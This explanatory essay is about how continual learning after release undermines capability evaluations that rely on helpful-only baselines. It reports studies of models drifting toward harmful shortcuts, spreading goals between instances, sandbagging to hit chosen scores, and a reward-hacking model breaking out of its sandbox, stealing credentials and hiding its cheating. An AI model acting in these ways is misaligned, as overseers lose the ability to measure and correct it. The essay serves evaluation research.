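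Another of their experiments resembles SalesBot more closely. A simulated customer service agent dealt with users for 100 rounds and remembered the ratings they gave it. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it abruptly became much worse. In the ten rounds before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

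Shao and colleagues then tested seven leading models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. On average, the models acted against the user or the business 71.8% of the time, and they never did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how easily the models pick up a bad lesson, not how often one would arise in practice.

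A learned disposition can also lower performance. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model a choice between using a coding tool, which cost more, and reasoning without it. One version had been trained to use the tool when appropriate. After five rounds of experience with easy problems, this version's tool use on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Its weights had not changed and the tool was still available, so much of the lost performance was probably recoverable. An evaluator could mistake a habit like this for a loss of capability or for sandbagging.

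### Reflection that reorganises values

A system might also change its goals by thinking about them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes "value systematization", in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares mainly about maximising welfare.

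SalesBot might have instructions to be honest and to keep customers happy. After the two conflict a few times, it could save a note saying that honesty matters because it keeps customers happy. The note resolves the conflict, but it also permits SalesBot to lie whenever a lie would keep a customer happy.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives several reasons to expect such reflection. Working out how to reach a goal involves asking whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and an agent may ask the same about its higher goals when they conflict or when a new situation leaves its instructions unclear. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes the model will reflect on its values and endorse them. A change in beliefs could also prompt reflection, for instance if an agent that values conscious welfare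 came to doubt that consciousness exists. A system with a lasting memory can save its conclusions and act on them later.

One weakness of the argument, which the post acknowledges, is that an agent can reflect on how to achieve something without asking whether it is worth achieving. Developers may also train agents not to question their instructions. According to the post, several other researchers disagree with its account of what would set off value systematization. The result would not always be bad, since people have widened their moral concern to include animals by this kind of reasoning.

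There is little experimental evidence either way. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed in a bidding game and revised their strategies by reflecting on the results. They became more deceptive even though honest strategies could still work, and they justified or denied their deception to reconcile it with their instructions. This shows that reflection can accompany a change in behaviour, but competition had rewarded deception from the start, so the agents' reasoning may have rationalised a strategy that was already working.

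### Spread between instances

Instances that share a memory or a set of weights can pass on harmful behavior as well as useful facts. If one instance of SalesBot learns a misleading pitch in one shop and saves it to shared memory, every other instance can use it the same day.

Han and colleagues tested how behaviour spreads through a shared history. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and each could see what the others had done and earned. Colluders gained 20% of their capital if enough agents colluded and lost 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. When success required two or four colluders, collusion increased over three rounds, even among models trained to avoid it. When it required six or eight, early failures discouraged further attempts. Agents that share a history thus copy whatever has visibly worked, which may include good behaviour.

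*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which one agent wrote and revised the instructions for another. After researchers planted misleading tasks in the benchmark, the first agent added an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further development on a clean benchmark. The instruction was a bad practice rather than a goal, but a goal written into the same place could persist in the same way.

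Goals might also spread because they give a system a reason to spread them. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, argues that a system with long-term goals benefits if other instances share them, since they can then work towards the same end. A system has no such reason to spread a preference about formatting. In most known cases, models influence each other through people or the internet. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post text that helps others bring up the same persona. For a time, xAI's Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X, which Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites as a case of an unintended trait spreading during deployment.

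Redwood Research considers this kind of spread the most plausible near-term way for a company's AI systems to become consistently hostile to its interests. A rare goal might appear only when an instance receives an unusually ambitious task after release, so earlier tests would miss it even if the model hid nothing from the evaluators. That instance could then spread the goal to others through shared code or memory files, or by tampering with the servers that run them.

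Redwood still calls this quite unlikely with the models it discusses, because they are unreliable and poor at planning and at hiding what they do. A company could point out that earlier deployments showed no sign of it. Redwood replies that this is weak reassurance if models keep getting more reliable and better at planning and concealment.

### Drift, stable goals and hidden abilities

These studies are good evidence that a system's behaviour can drift as it learns. Researchers have found this with different models and with both memory and weight updates, and Cursor found it in a product. Most of the experiments used small or older models on simulated tasks, so they don't show how large the effect would be in current products.

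A stable goal is harder to demonstrate because it shows only when something blocks the system's usual way of getting a result. El and Zou scored individual pitches, and Zhao and colleagues counted successful harmful requests, so neither measurement can distinguish a stable goal from a habit.

The clearest example of something like a goal comes from laboratory training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Anthropic model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tried to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks. Hacker-Opus pursued high scores across different settings and worked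 around obstacles, as the definition of a goal requires.

However, the model seemed to care only about reward in the current task. It appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when it could not earn a high reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or to earn reward beyond the current task. Ordinary behavioural tests were also poor at revealing that anything was wrong.

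Only some goals give a system a reason to hide its abilities. OpenAI distinguishes models that pursue a grader's approval for its own sake from models that pursue it to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. A model of the first kind would normally try its hardest on a capability test, because its goal is a high score. For SalesBot to deliberately underperform on a persuasion test, its goal would have to extend beyond the test. It would also have to recognise the test, expect a high score to lead to restrictions on its selling, and be able to fail convincingly.

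None of the studies above reports a system that learned all this from deployment. Hacker-Opus repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, but it did so to cheat on a task, not to hide its abilities. The claim that goals learned in deployment will lead systems to sandbag therefore rests on argument.

Hidden abilities might also arise without any such reasoning. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that repeated selection favours versions that merely appear safe. Suppose the shop tests every update to SalesBot and reverses those that score too high on manipulation. The remaining updates will include harmless ones, but also ones whose effects the test misses. After many rounds, SalesBot could be far more manipulative than its scores suggest, even if it never planned to deceive anyone. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises a related concern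 that a system could overfit to an evaluation it undergoes repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into its learning. The selection argument is plausible, but it depends on how good the tests are and how often they influence which updates are kept.

### Whether character training and readable updates can limit drift

Character training tries to give a model a stable personality and values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve enough for its effects to survive a good deal of later learning, and suggests that developers could do a little more of this training before each daily update. Chan suggests a related approach, in which a system protects its fundamental beliefs while experience changes less fundamental ones.

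Existing experiments are less encouraging. Shao and colleagues gave one self-trained model extra safety training, which raised its rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the versions trained to use the coding tool did better at first, then lost accuracy faster than the untrained version and ended slightly below it. Light training can therefore wear off, but these experiments did not test whether the much heavier training that leading developers use would last.

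The other reply is that developers can choose safer forms of learning. An operator can read, filter and delete lessons stored as text. Developers can also limit how far updates move the system from the version that evaluators tested, which keeps the test results more informative.

Without the lessons in memory, Zhao and colleagues' agents behaved much as they had at the start, so an operator could probably undo the drift by clearing the memory. Reading it would have been less useful, because every lesson came from a harmless task and an inspector checking them one by one would have found nothing to remove. Telling Shao and colleagues' coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far short of the original 99.4%. Text memories are also easy to copy, which could make it easier for an agent to pass on its goals.

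Developers may not accept these limits if they make systems less capable. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a system would have to update its weights continually to keep inventing new fields of knowledge, and he doubts that language models could invent them even with such updates. The post on safety and alignment predicts that companies will keep systems with unlimited, unreadable updates mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them. It adds that if such systems are much more capable, competition from open models could push companies to release the systems themselves.

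## How helpful-only models are used to measure capability

For models with fixed weights, evaluators usually find out what lies behind a refusal by testing a helpful-only version.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it to act as an assistant, which includes carrying out instructions and refusing dangerous ones. To make a helpful-only version, a developer can either skip the refusal training or train the refusals away afterwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of that model, mentions both a model with its safeguards "trained away" and a variant "without harmlessness training". Redwood Research notes that removing refusals takes very few training examples, since "do not refuse" is a simple rule to learn.

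A helpful-only model is a version of a model whose training to refuse malicious requests has been removed or left out, so its weights differ from the released model's. A product with looser filters can have the same weights as a more restricted one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two run on identical weights, and Fable adds safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and computer security. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use directly, is not a helpful-only model, because its training still leads it to refuse some malicious requests.

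### Refusal and inability

When a model refuses a task, an evaluator cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model could have done it. In one test, Mythos Preview had to trick another model into explaining how to make methamphetamine. In five of the transcripts that Anthropic reviewed by hand, Mythos Preview submitted a good answer and then said it refused to take part on ethical grounds. In another, it refused without attempting the task.

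A helpful-only version can also show that a model lacks an ability. One of Anthropic's tests measures how well a model can plan and run a covert influence campaign in a simulation. The fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused, which left its level of skill unknown. Its helpful-only version took part and, Anthropic reports, remained well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did better, scoring in a range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have become too easy and the people being manipulated were simulated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model's helpful-only version between the other two, a ranking that would not have been possible if the versions had refused the task.

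### Which version Anthropic tests

Anthropic tests the final version of a model by default and uses a helpful-only version where refusals would distort the measurement. The table compares its choices for two models.

| Evaluation | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert red teaming in biology and chemistry | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
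| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Several snapshots, with several scores from the helpful-only one |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Final version |
| Transcripts checked for sandbagging | 403 final, 597 helpful-only | 300 final, 500 helpful-only |

Tests of AI research skills seldom provoke refusals, so Anthropic ran them on the final Mythos Preview.

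Trials with human participants need a cooperative model, because if the model kept refusing, the trial would measure its refusals more than its usefulness. In one Anthropic trial, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve participants who used the helpful-only Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for ten participants who used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

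These trials take so long that Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot from training. The company compared snapshots on automated tests and concluded that the earlier one had dangerous capabilities similar to those of the final model.

A helpful-only version refuses less than the final model but doesn't always score higher. In SHADE-Arena, an agent must complete a long task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. The final Mythos Preview succeeded in about 4–5% of attempts under realistic conditions, and the helpful-only version did slightly worse. The final version refused some tasks involving weapons, data theft or disabling the monitoring. Those refusals probably didn't lower its score much, because no model Anthropic tested completed any of those tasks undetected.

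Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. Expert testers also noticed flaws in its scientific reasoning, such as overstating what a design could achieve. The final version had some of the same flaws, but Anthropic thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version.

Anthropic reported the highest score any version of Mythos Preview reached on the automated biology tests. This makes sense because a high score shows that the ability exists, while a low score can have several causes.

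Anthropic also searched for signs that Mythos Preview was holding back, or "sandbagging". It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. Of these, 597 were a random sample from the helpful-only version's biology tests, and 403 came from the final version's tests in other subjects. A researcher then read the suspicious transcripts, none of which came from the helpful-only version. Anthropic counts 20 of them, but its breakdown adds up to 21. A similar review of Claude Opus 4.6, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also included two partially trained snapshots. For Mythos 5.1, none of the 800 transcripts scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

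These reviews are only weak evidence that the models performed as well as they could. They can catch a model that writes about holding back or makes an obvious mistake on purpose, but they would probably miss one that gives a plausible wrong answer and shows no sign of intent in its reasoning.

### The argument for trusting a helpful-only score

Redwood Research sets out how a developer could argue that prompting a helpful-only model is enough to bring out its capabilities. The argument consists of three claims:

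1. The developer has adequately listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

Redwood's list includes sandbagging, harm aversion and human imitation. Harm aversion is a reluctance to do dangerous tasks, which can emerge even in a model trained only to be helpful. Human imitation matters when a model could do better than a person. For instance, an evaluator might ask a model to fool a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The model might write what a person would write instead of working out what would fool the probe.

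Redwood doesn't present this list as complete, and it may be impossible to prove that any such list is complete. Anthropic's experience suggests a possible addition, which is that training a model to be helpful-only may also make its reasoning worse.

Training can only correct behaviour that occurs during training. Harm aversion tends to affect many kinds of harmful task. If CodeBot is reluctant to write exploits, it will probably also be reluctant to write phishing emails and spyware. Developers can therefore include some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training, so that the reluctance shows up and is penalised. Sandbagging can be much more selective, or "concentrated", as Redwood calls it. CodeBot could fail only the few tests that decide whether it faces restrictions, and do its best on everything else.

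A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If a behaviour appears independently on a share q of training tasks, the chance that it never appears in n tasks is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose the training includes 200 dangerous tasks and CodeBot has a 10% chance of refusing each one. The chance that it never refuses is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. If CodeBot instead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sandbagging on each of 5,000 training tasks, the chance that it never sandbags during training is about 61%. Even if it sandbags once, a single correction may not remove the behavior. A model that can tell training from evaluation might not sandbag during training at all.

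Mythos 5.1's helpful-only version still occasionally refuses requests, which shows that even harm aversion doesn't always disappear completely. Refusals are a smaller problem than sandbagging because evaluators can see them and rephrase the request or use another version's score.

One way to support the remaining claim, that concentrated sandbagging is unlikely, is to show that the model can't come up with the strategy. Redwood compares the model to a prisoner whose warden asks him to try to escape, so that the warden can see how clever he is. Most people would realise they shouldn't try their hardest. Redwood thought the models available when it wrote the essay could barely reason this way, and probably not reliably.

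More recent evidence weakens that argument. In one transcript that Anthropic reviewed, Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the answers to a prediction task. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but it chose less accurate ones because a near-perfect result might look suspicious. Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of sandbagging, since the model's stated aim was to hide its cheating rather than its ability. Still, the model accepted a worse result after considering how a human reviewer might react, and sandbagging requires much of the same reasoning.

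A developer can also look for odd patterns in the scores. If each new model has been better than the last at finding software flaws and the latest one isn't, it may be sandbagging. A model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones also looks suspicious, because models tend to do better on easy problems. Redwood cites work by Weij and colleagues showing that such patterns can make sandbagging very easy to detect. However, some skills improve unpredictably even when models try their best, so an odd score on those skills is only weak evidence of sandbagging.

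Redwood argues that these checks and the training together make sandbagging harder to sustain. The gap is easier to notice if a model underperforms on only a few tasks, and training is more likely to remove the behaviour if it underperforms on many. For example, a model that put unusually many bugs into important safety research would look suspicious, while one that did all research badly would have engineers trying to improve it. The argument is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling probes, because there is no expected score to compare with.

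The argument is therefore convincing for refusals and other widespread habits, but much less so for selective sandbagging. To show that a model can't hide its abilities, a developer has to test its ability to hide things, and the model could underperform on that test too. Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't keep secrets well enough to evade its alignment assessment, but acknowledged that sandbagging could have affected this conclusion because it hadn't fine-tuned the model on the specific tasks. Redwood recommends this fine-tuning when a developer can't rule out sandbagging by other means.

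### When a helpful-only score is a valid baseline

A helpful-only score is informative about another version only if the two have much the same abilities and the helpful-only version has no reason to underperform. Let C be what the tested model can do, H what its helpful-only version can do, and S the score that the helpful-only version gets. Then

C − S = (C − H) + (H − S).

The left side is the capability the evaluator misses. C − H is the capability the helpful-only version lacks, and H − S is the capability it has but doesn't show.

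Suppose CodeBot could break 12 of the 40 practice programs if it tried. Its helpful-only version could break only 10 because the extra training reduced its skill, and it breaks only 3 because it holds back. The evaluator's score of 3 understates CodeBot's capability by 9 programs, 2 because of lost skill and 7 because of underperformance.

Developers can look for lost skill by giving both versions harmless tasks that call for similar abilities, where neither has an obvious reason to refuse or fail. If the two versions score similarly, they probably have similar skills. The evidence is weaker when the baseline is an older snapshot, as in Anthropic's human trials, because two snapshots can match on short automated tests and still differ on the long, open-ended work that the trials measure.

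It is harder to check that the helpful-only version has no reason to underperform, because both versions come from the same pretrained model and share any later training done before the developer split them.

Suppose that during this shared training CodeBot acquired a goal that restrictions would obstruct, and learned that high scores on exploit tests lead to restrictions. Both versions would inherit the goal. The helpful-only training would teach one version to stop refusing, but would have little effect on sandbagging that never appeared during that training. That version would then accept every request in the exploit test and return code that almost worked. The two versions would get similarly low scores, so reporting the higher score wouldn't show what CodeBot can do. This could happen even if CodeBot's weights never changed after release.

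If the goal instead arose after the split, in training that only the released version received, the helpful-only version would not have it and would try its best on the exploit test. Its higher score would then show what the released version could do, as long as the two versions still had the same skills.

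## Why a model that has kept learning has no helpful-only counterpart

Suppose CodeBot acquires a goal after release that gives it a reason to do badly on exploit tests. The helpful-only version that the developer made before release never did CodeBot's job, so it doesn't have this goal and will try its best on the tests. But it also lacks everything CodeBot learned on the job, so its results show only what CodeBot could do on release day. Only CodeBot itself has its current skills, and it also has the goal.

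No single publication seems to make this argument in full, but its parts appear in several.

Redwood Research describes elicitation as replacing an untrusted model with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the original. A helpful-only model can serve as the stand-in on release day. Redwood warns that developers may struggle to specify a stand-in when a deployment keeps changing, for instance when outsiders keep finding better ways to train and equip an open model. A system that learns from its own work creates the same difficulty even if no outsider modifies it.

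According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, current tests assume that a system either stays the same after release or changes only because a user fine-tunes it. Testing a version without safety training covers the second possibility fairly well, since a user who fine-tunes a model may remove its refusals. But that version lacks the skills a model could gain from six months of learning after release.

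Developers also can't simply extract the skills from the current system. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that "safety weights" and "capability weights" are not separate, so learning can alter both. In its example, CodeBot learns about exploits from legitimate discussions with security researchers. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and become more cautious in response. That would lower its test scores even if it had no plan to deceive.

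*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* says that safety measures have so far had a "last-mover advantage", because developers apply them at the end and no later training undoes them. Making a helpful-only version before release depends on the same advantage, since it works as long as the released model doesn't change in important ways afterwards.

A developer can still train away the refusals of a system that has been learning for months, but has no version of it known to have the new skills without the new goals. The lack of such a version matters only if the system has a reason to underperform that ordinary helpful-only training would not remove.

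### What a score of 32% can mean

The following numbers are invented. In March, before release, evaluators give CodeBot's helpful-only version 200 practice programs with known flaws, and it breaks into 60 of them, or 30%. In September they give the same test to the CodeBot that customers are using. This version no longer refuses requests to break into programs, and it breaks into 64 of them, or 32%.

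Let S be the score, C the true capability and W whatever the system withholds, all in percentage points. Then

S = C − W.

W includes refusals, learned habits and sandbagging. C is the score CodeBot would get if it tried its best, and nobody observes it directly.

In March, the evaluators had reason to assume that the helpful-only version had a W close to zero and the same skills as the released version, so they could take 30% as an estimate of C. In September they have no reason to assume either, and the same score could occur in very different situations.

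| What happened by September | True capability | Withheld | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBot learned almost nothing relevant | 32% | 0 points | 32% |
| It improved somewhat and holds back a little | 40% | 8 points | 32% |
| It became twice as capable and holds back nearly all the gain | 60% | 28 points | 32% |

With 200 programs, chance alone typically moves a score by about three points, so the rise from 30% to 32% may not be real. A test with more programs would reduce that error, but it would still measure only the difference between C and W.

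Running the old helpful-only version again doesn't help either. Its weights haven't changed, so it scores about 30% as before. If G is the capability CodeBot has gained since release, its true capability is now 30 + G, and the difference between the two scores is

(30 + G − W) − 30 = G − W = 2.

If CodeBot's score rises by 2 points, it may have gained 2 points and withheld none, or gained 30 and withheld 28. A learning gain calculated from test scores is too low by the amount the system withholds.

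A system that is holding back could still land this close to its old score, because models can aim for a particular score. In *AI Sandbagging* (2025), van der Weij et al. got both leading and smaller models to hit chosen scores on a capability test, either by prompting them or by "password-locking" them, which means training a model to show its full ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers made these models underperform, so the experiments don't show that a model would choose to.

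A score of 32% doesn't make hidden skill likely. If the evaluators thought before the test that there was a 5% chance of the last situation in the table, and a CodeBot in that situation would aim for roughly its old score, they should still think the chance is about 5%, because the test gave them almost no evidence either way. A score of 60% would have been much more useful, since it would have shown that the system could break into 120 programs.

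The March version is still useful as a baseline. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the further training of existing models for professional work, argues that an evaluation must establish both what the model can do now and what has changed since the starting version. Evaluators can detect forgetting only by making this comparison, and forgetting may affect skills that nobody thought to test. If CodeBot scored 15% in September, the March result would show that it had lost some skill or was withholding it.

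Individual answers may also help show whether CodeBot is imitating its March version. Van der Weij and colleagues had only mediocre success in making a model copy a weaker model's answers. To imitate its March version, CodeBot would have to match both how many programs that version failed to break into and which ones. An evaluator should be suspicious if CodeBot breaks into programs that were too hard for the March version but fails on ones that version broke into easily. However, CodeBot could also produce this pattern if it had learned some skills and forgotten others.

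### Removing the refusals from the current snapshot

A valid baseline needs roughly the same skills as the system it stands in for, and no reason to underperform. The simplest way to match the skills is to start from the system itself. In September, the developer saves a snapshot of CodeBot, switches off learning in the snapshot and trains away its refusals, as it did with the release version.

This keeps nearly everything CodeBot has learned. The extra training may overwrite a little of it, which the developer can check by running harmless programming tasks before and after. If refusals were the only thing lowering the score, the new version might score 60%, and that score would measure what CodeBot can do.

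Sandbagging can survive this training, as it can before release. In Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, the variant trained to accept harmful requests did no better on the SHADE-Arena side tasks, which gave some assurance that refusals weren't lowering the score. But Anthropic couldn't rule out sandbagging for other reasons, because it hadn't fine-tuned the model on these tasks and the model could probably tell that they were tests.

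Anthropic still thought sandbagging was unlikely, partly because scores on these tasks had risen by plausible amounts from one generation of models to the next, and it doubted that Mythos Preview could have matched that trend on purpose. This argument is harder to make for a system that learns after release. Nobody has a record of how fast such systems normally improve, so a gain of two points in six months might be typical or suspiciously low.

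Converting a model once takes little work, because removing refusals requires few examples. The work adds up because evaluators must repeat the conversion, the skill checks and the capability tests each time the system has changed enough to matter. Chan asks what would happen if every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, or if half of the world's adults had a personal assistant that learned about their lives. She considers current evaluations too expensive to run continually. With that many systems, evaluators could convert and test only a small sample, and they could infer little from the results about a system with an unusual history.

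### Giving a helpful-only twin the same experience

The developer could also let the helpful-only version keep learning, giving it the same experience as CodeBot from release day and updating it in the same way. If it learned the same skills, it would meet one of the conditions for a valid baseline.

But what CodeBot experiences depends partly on its own actions. Suppose a customer asks for help with a software flaw and CodeBot refuses. The customer explains that she has permission to test the program, and CodeBot gives her a partial answer. The twin would have written an exploit straight away. The record contains no reaction to that exploit, so the twin can't learn from it whether the exploit would have worked. If the twin instead learns by imitating CodeBot's replies, it learns to refuse.

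Pacchiardi and colleagues say this feedback between a system and its surroundings is one reason copies of the same system diverge. They think it plausible that small initial differences could grow very quickly. The helpful-only twin starts with a larger difference than most copies, because its developer has changed how it responds to a whole class of requests.

A twin that followed CodeBot closely would have the opposite problem. If the experience gave CodeBot a goal as well as skills, it would probably give the twin that goal too. Changing how fast the twin learns may not prevent this, since no learning-rate schedule solved the problem in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

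The developer might get further by editing the record to keep the parts that teach the twin skills and remove those that teach it the goal. There is some evidence that training can change skills and goals separately. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compared training interventions that left models with different amounts of misalignment. The models scored similarly on most of the eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

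*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) had models learn a series of ordinary tasks, including maths and medical questions. After standard training, 36.7% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded against a Qwen2.5 model and 44.2% against a Llama-3.1 model. When the researchers trained only on examples that called for moderate changes to the weights, the rates were 10.2% and 18.3%, and the models did better on the tasks overall.

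This is encouraging, but the skills in these experiments were general or harmless. An exploit-writing skill and a goal of getting exploits to work could come from the same conversations. Removing them would remove both the skill and the goal, again leaving the twin less skilled than CodeBot. The developer would also have to know which goal to look for.

Comparing two twins could at least show whether an edit had made a difference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each model trained to show a bad behaviour with a control that has the same settings and random seed and differs only in its training answers. These controls help separate the effects of the answers from those of lost capability, and lost capability explained only a small part of the changes in behaviour.

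A developer could likewise train one twin on CodeBot's original record and another on the edited one. If the twin with the edited record did much better on the exploit test, training on the original record probably made the other twin hold back. If both scored 32%, they might both lack the skill, the edit might have left in the part that made them hold back, or the edit might have removed the skill along with the goal.

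Using more twins would help if goals arise partly by chance. Suppose each of five twins has an independent 80% chance of acquiring CodeBot's goal. The chance that all five acquire it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one twin tries its best. Its high score would reveal the skill that the others were hiding. In practice, twins that learn from the same record are unlikely to acquire goals independently, so the chance that at least one lacks the goal would be lower.

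Each twin needs roughly as much computing as CodeBot's own learning. The developer also has to keep detailed records of customers' sessions and guard a model that refuses nothing and becomes steadily more capable.

### Giving the learned memory to the old helpful-only model

If CodeBot learns only by writing notes, its weights in September are the same as in March. The developer can easily copy the notes to the helpful-only version from March. That version then differs from the deployed CodeBot only in how the developer handled its refusals, so the two should have nearly the same skills.

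Some skill may still be lost. The helpful-only training may have made the model worse at using notes, and the notes may rely on tools that the test doesn't provide. Notes about past refusals could also make the model refuse again, as Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest.

The notes can also give a disposition to a model that never had the experiences they describe, as Shao and colleagues' invented histories of rewarded shortcuts did. If CodeBot's file records that high exploit scores led to restrictions, and presents restrictions as something to avoid, the helpful-only version may behave as CodeBot does.

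*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a similar dilemma in untrusted monitoring, where a company uses one copy of a model to watch another copy it doesn't trust. If the monitor can read the shared memory, the two copies may be able to collude through it. Without the memory, the monitor is less capable than the copy it is watching.

Text has the advantage that evaluators can remove parts of it. They can run the exploit test with the whole file, then with different groups of notes removed. If the score rises from 32% to 55% without one group, those notes were lowering it. The reason might be innocent, since some memory systems in *Continual Learning Bench* stored false lessons that made them perform worse. Either way, the evaluators would know that CodeBot can score about 55% with the remaining notes.

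This works best when a few notes are responsible. It would be much less useful if hundreds of harmless-looking notes each contributed a little, because removing them could remove the useful knowledge too.

### Adding the learned weight change

For parameter-based learning, the developer could try to transfer the weight change itself. Let W₀ be CodeBot's weights at release, W₁ its weights in September and H₀ the weights of the helpful-only version from March. CodeBot's learning changed its weights by W₁ − W₀, and adding this change to the helpful-only version gives

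H₀ + (W₁ − W₀).

Researchers call this kind of addition and subtraction "task arithmetic." It needs no further training and is especially easy if CodeBot stores what it learns in a LoRA adapter, because the developer can attach the same adapter to the other version.

Rearranging the terms shows what the result contains:

H₀ + (W₁ − W₀) = W₁ + (H₀ − W₀).

The right-hand side is CodeBot's September weights plus the change that removed its refusals in March. Adding the learned change to the old helpful-only model therefore gives the same weights as applying the old refusal removal to the current snapshot. This avoids new helpful-only training, but it also transfers the goal, because that change includes everything CodeBot learned.

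The combination could still behave differently from CodeBot. Each layer of a network works on the results of the layers before it, so the effects of changes to the weights don't simply add up. Two small changes may combine almost as if they were independent, but large ones can interfere with each other. The interference might weaken the goal, but it could equally damage the skills or bring back refusals.

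Harmless tasks can show whether the combined model kept the skills CodeBot learned. Suppose CodeBot scored 50% on ordinary debugging problems in March and scores 70% in September, while the helpful-only version scored 48% in March. If the combined model scores 67%, it has kept 19 of the 20 points CodeBot gained and is probably a fair stand-in for CodeBot's skill. If it scores 55%, it has kept only 7 points, and a low exploit score would be weak evidence that CodeBot can't write exploits.

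A developer might try to subtract the part of CodeBot's weight change that corresponds to the goal. To estimate that part, the developer could train another model to have the goal without the skills and measure how its weights change. This requires knowing what the goal is and being able to produce it separately. If the same weights support both the goal and the skills, the subtraction could also damage the skills.

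### How the level of learning affects the baseline

The baseline is easiest to recover when the system's weights haven't changed and what it has learned is readable text. For in-context learning, an evaluator can give the transcript of a session to the helpful-only version. For storage-based learning, the evaluator can give it the stored notes and then test which ones matter. In both cases the helpful-only version may also pick up the goal, but the evaluator has a good chance of separating the goal from at least some of the skills.

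Memories stored only as numbers are harder to work with, because they may be unreadable and a helpful-only version may not retrieve the same ones as the deployed model does. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes updates by how readable they are and by how far they can move a system from the version that evaluators tested. According to the post, the risks are likely to be much greater when updates are both unlimited and unreadable.

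The next most favourable case is a small weight change stored in a separate adapter. The developer can remove the adapter, attach it to another version of the model or keep adapters from different months. The developer can use these options to find out which month's learning changed a score, but not to separate skills from goals within one adapter.

A new method from Google might make larger changes separable too. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a model that first stores new information in short-term components, then moves it into previously unused parameters during a "sleep" phase. This could make it easier to tell what the model learned after release. However, the model then generates examples that mix knowledge from different domains and fine-tunes on some of them, which may spread the effects of the new information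 more widely. The separate parameters would also hold any goal the model acquired from the same experience.

Recovery is hardest after many large updates to all the weights, as in the method Cursor uses for Composer. The old helpful-only version is then far behind the current model, and adding the accumulated weight changes to it may not produce a working model. Removing refusals from the current snapshot preserves the most skill, but the evaluator must then rely on training that may not change the goal. If the system also keeps notes, giving them to the March version may not help much, because it may lack the skills the September version uses to apply them.

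### Whether small updates leave the old baseline valid

Much of what a system learns has little to do with dangerous capabilities. If CodeBot has picked up only one team's naming conventions, the helpful-only version from March is still a good baseline for its ability to write exploits. Cursor reported improvements of only a few percent from one comparison of its live training. Chan says the seriousness of the problem depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are.

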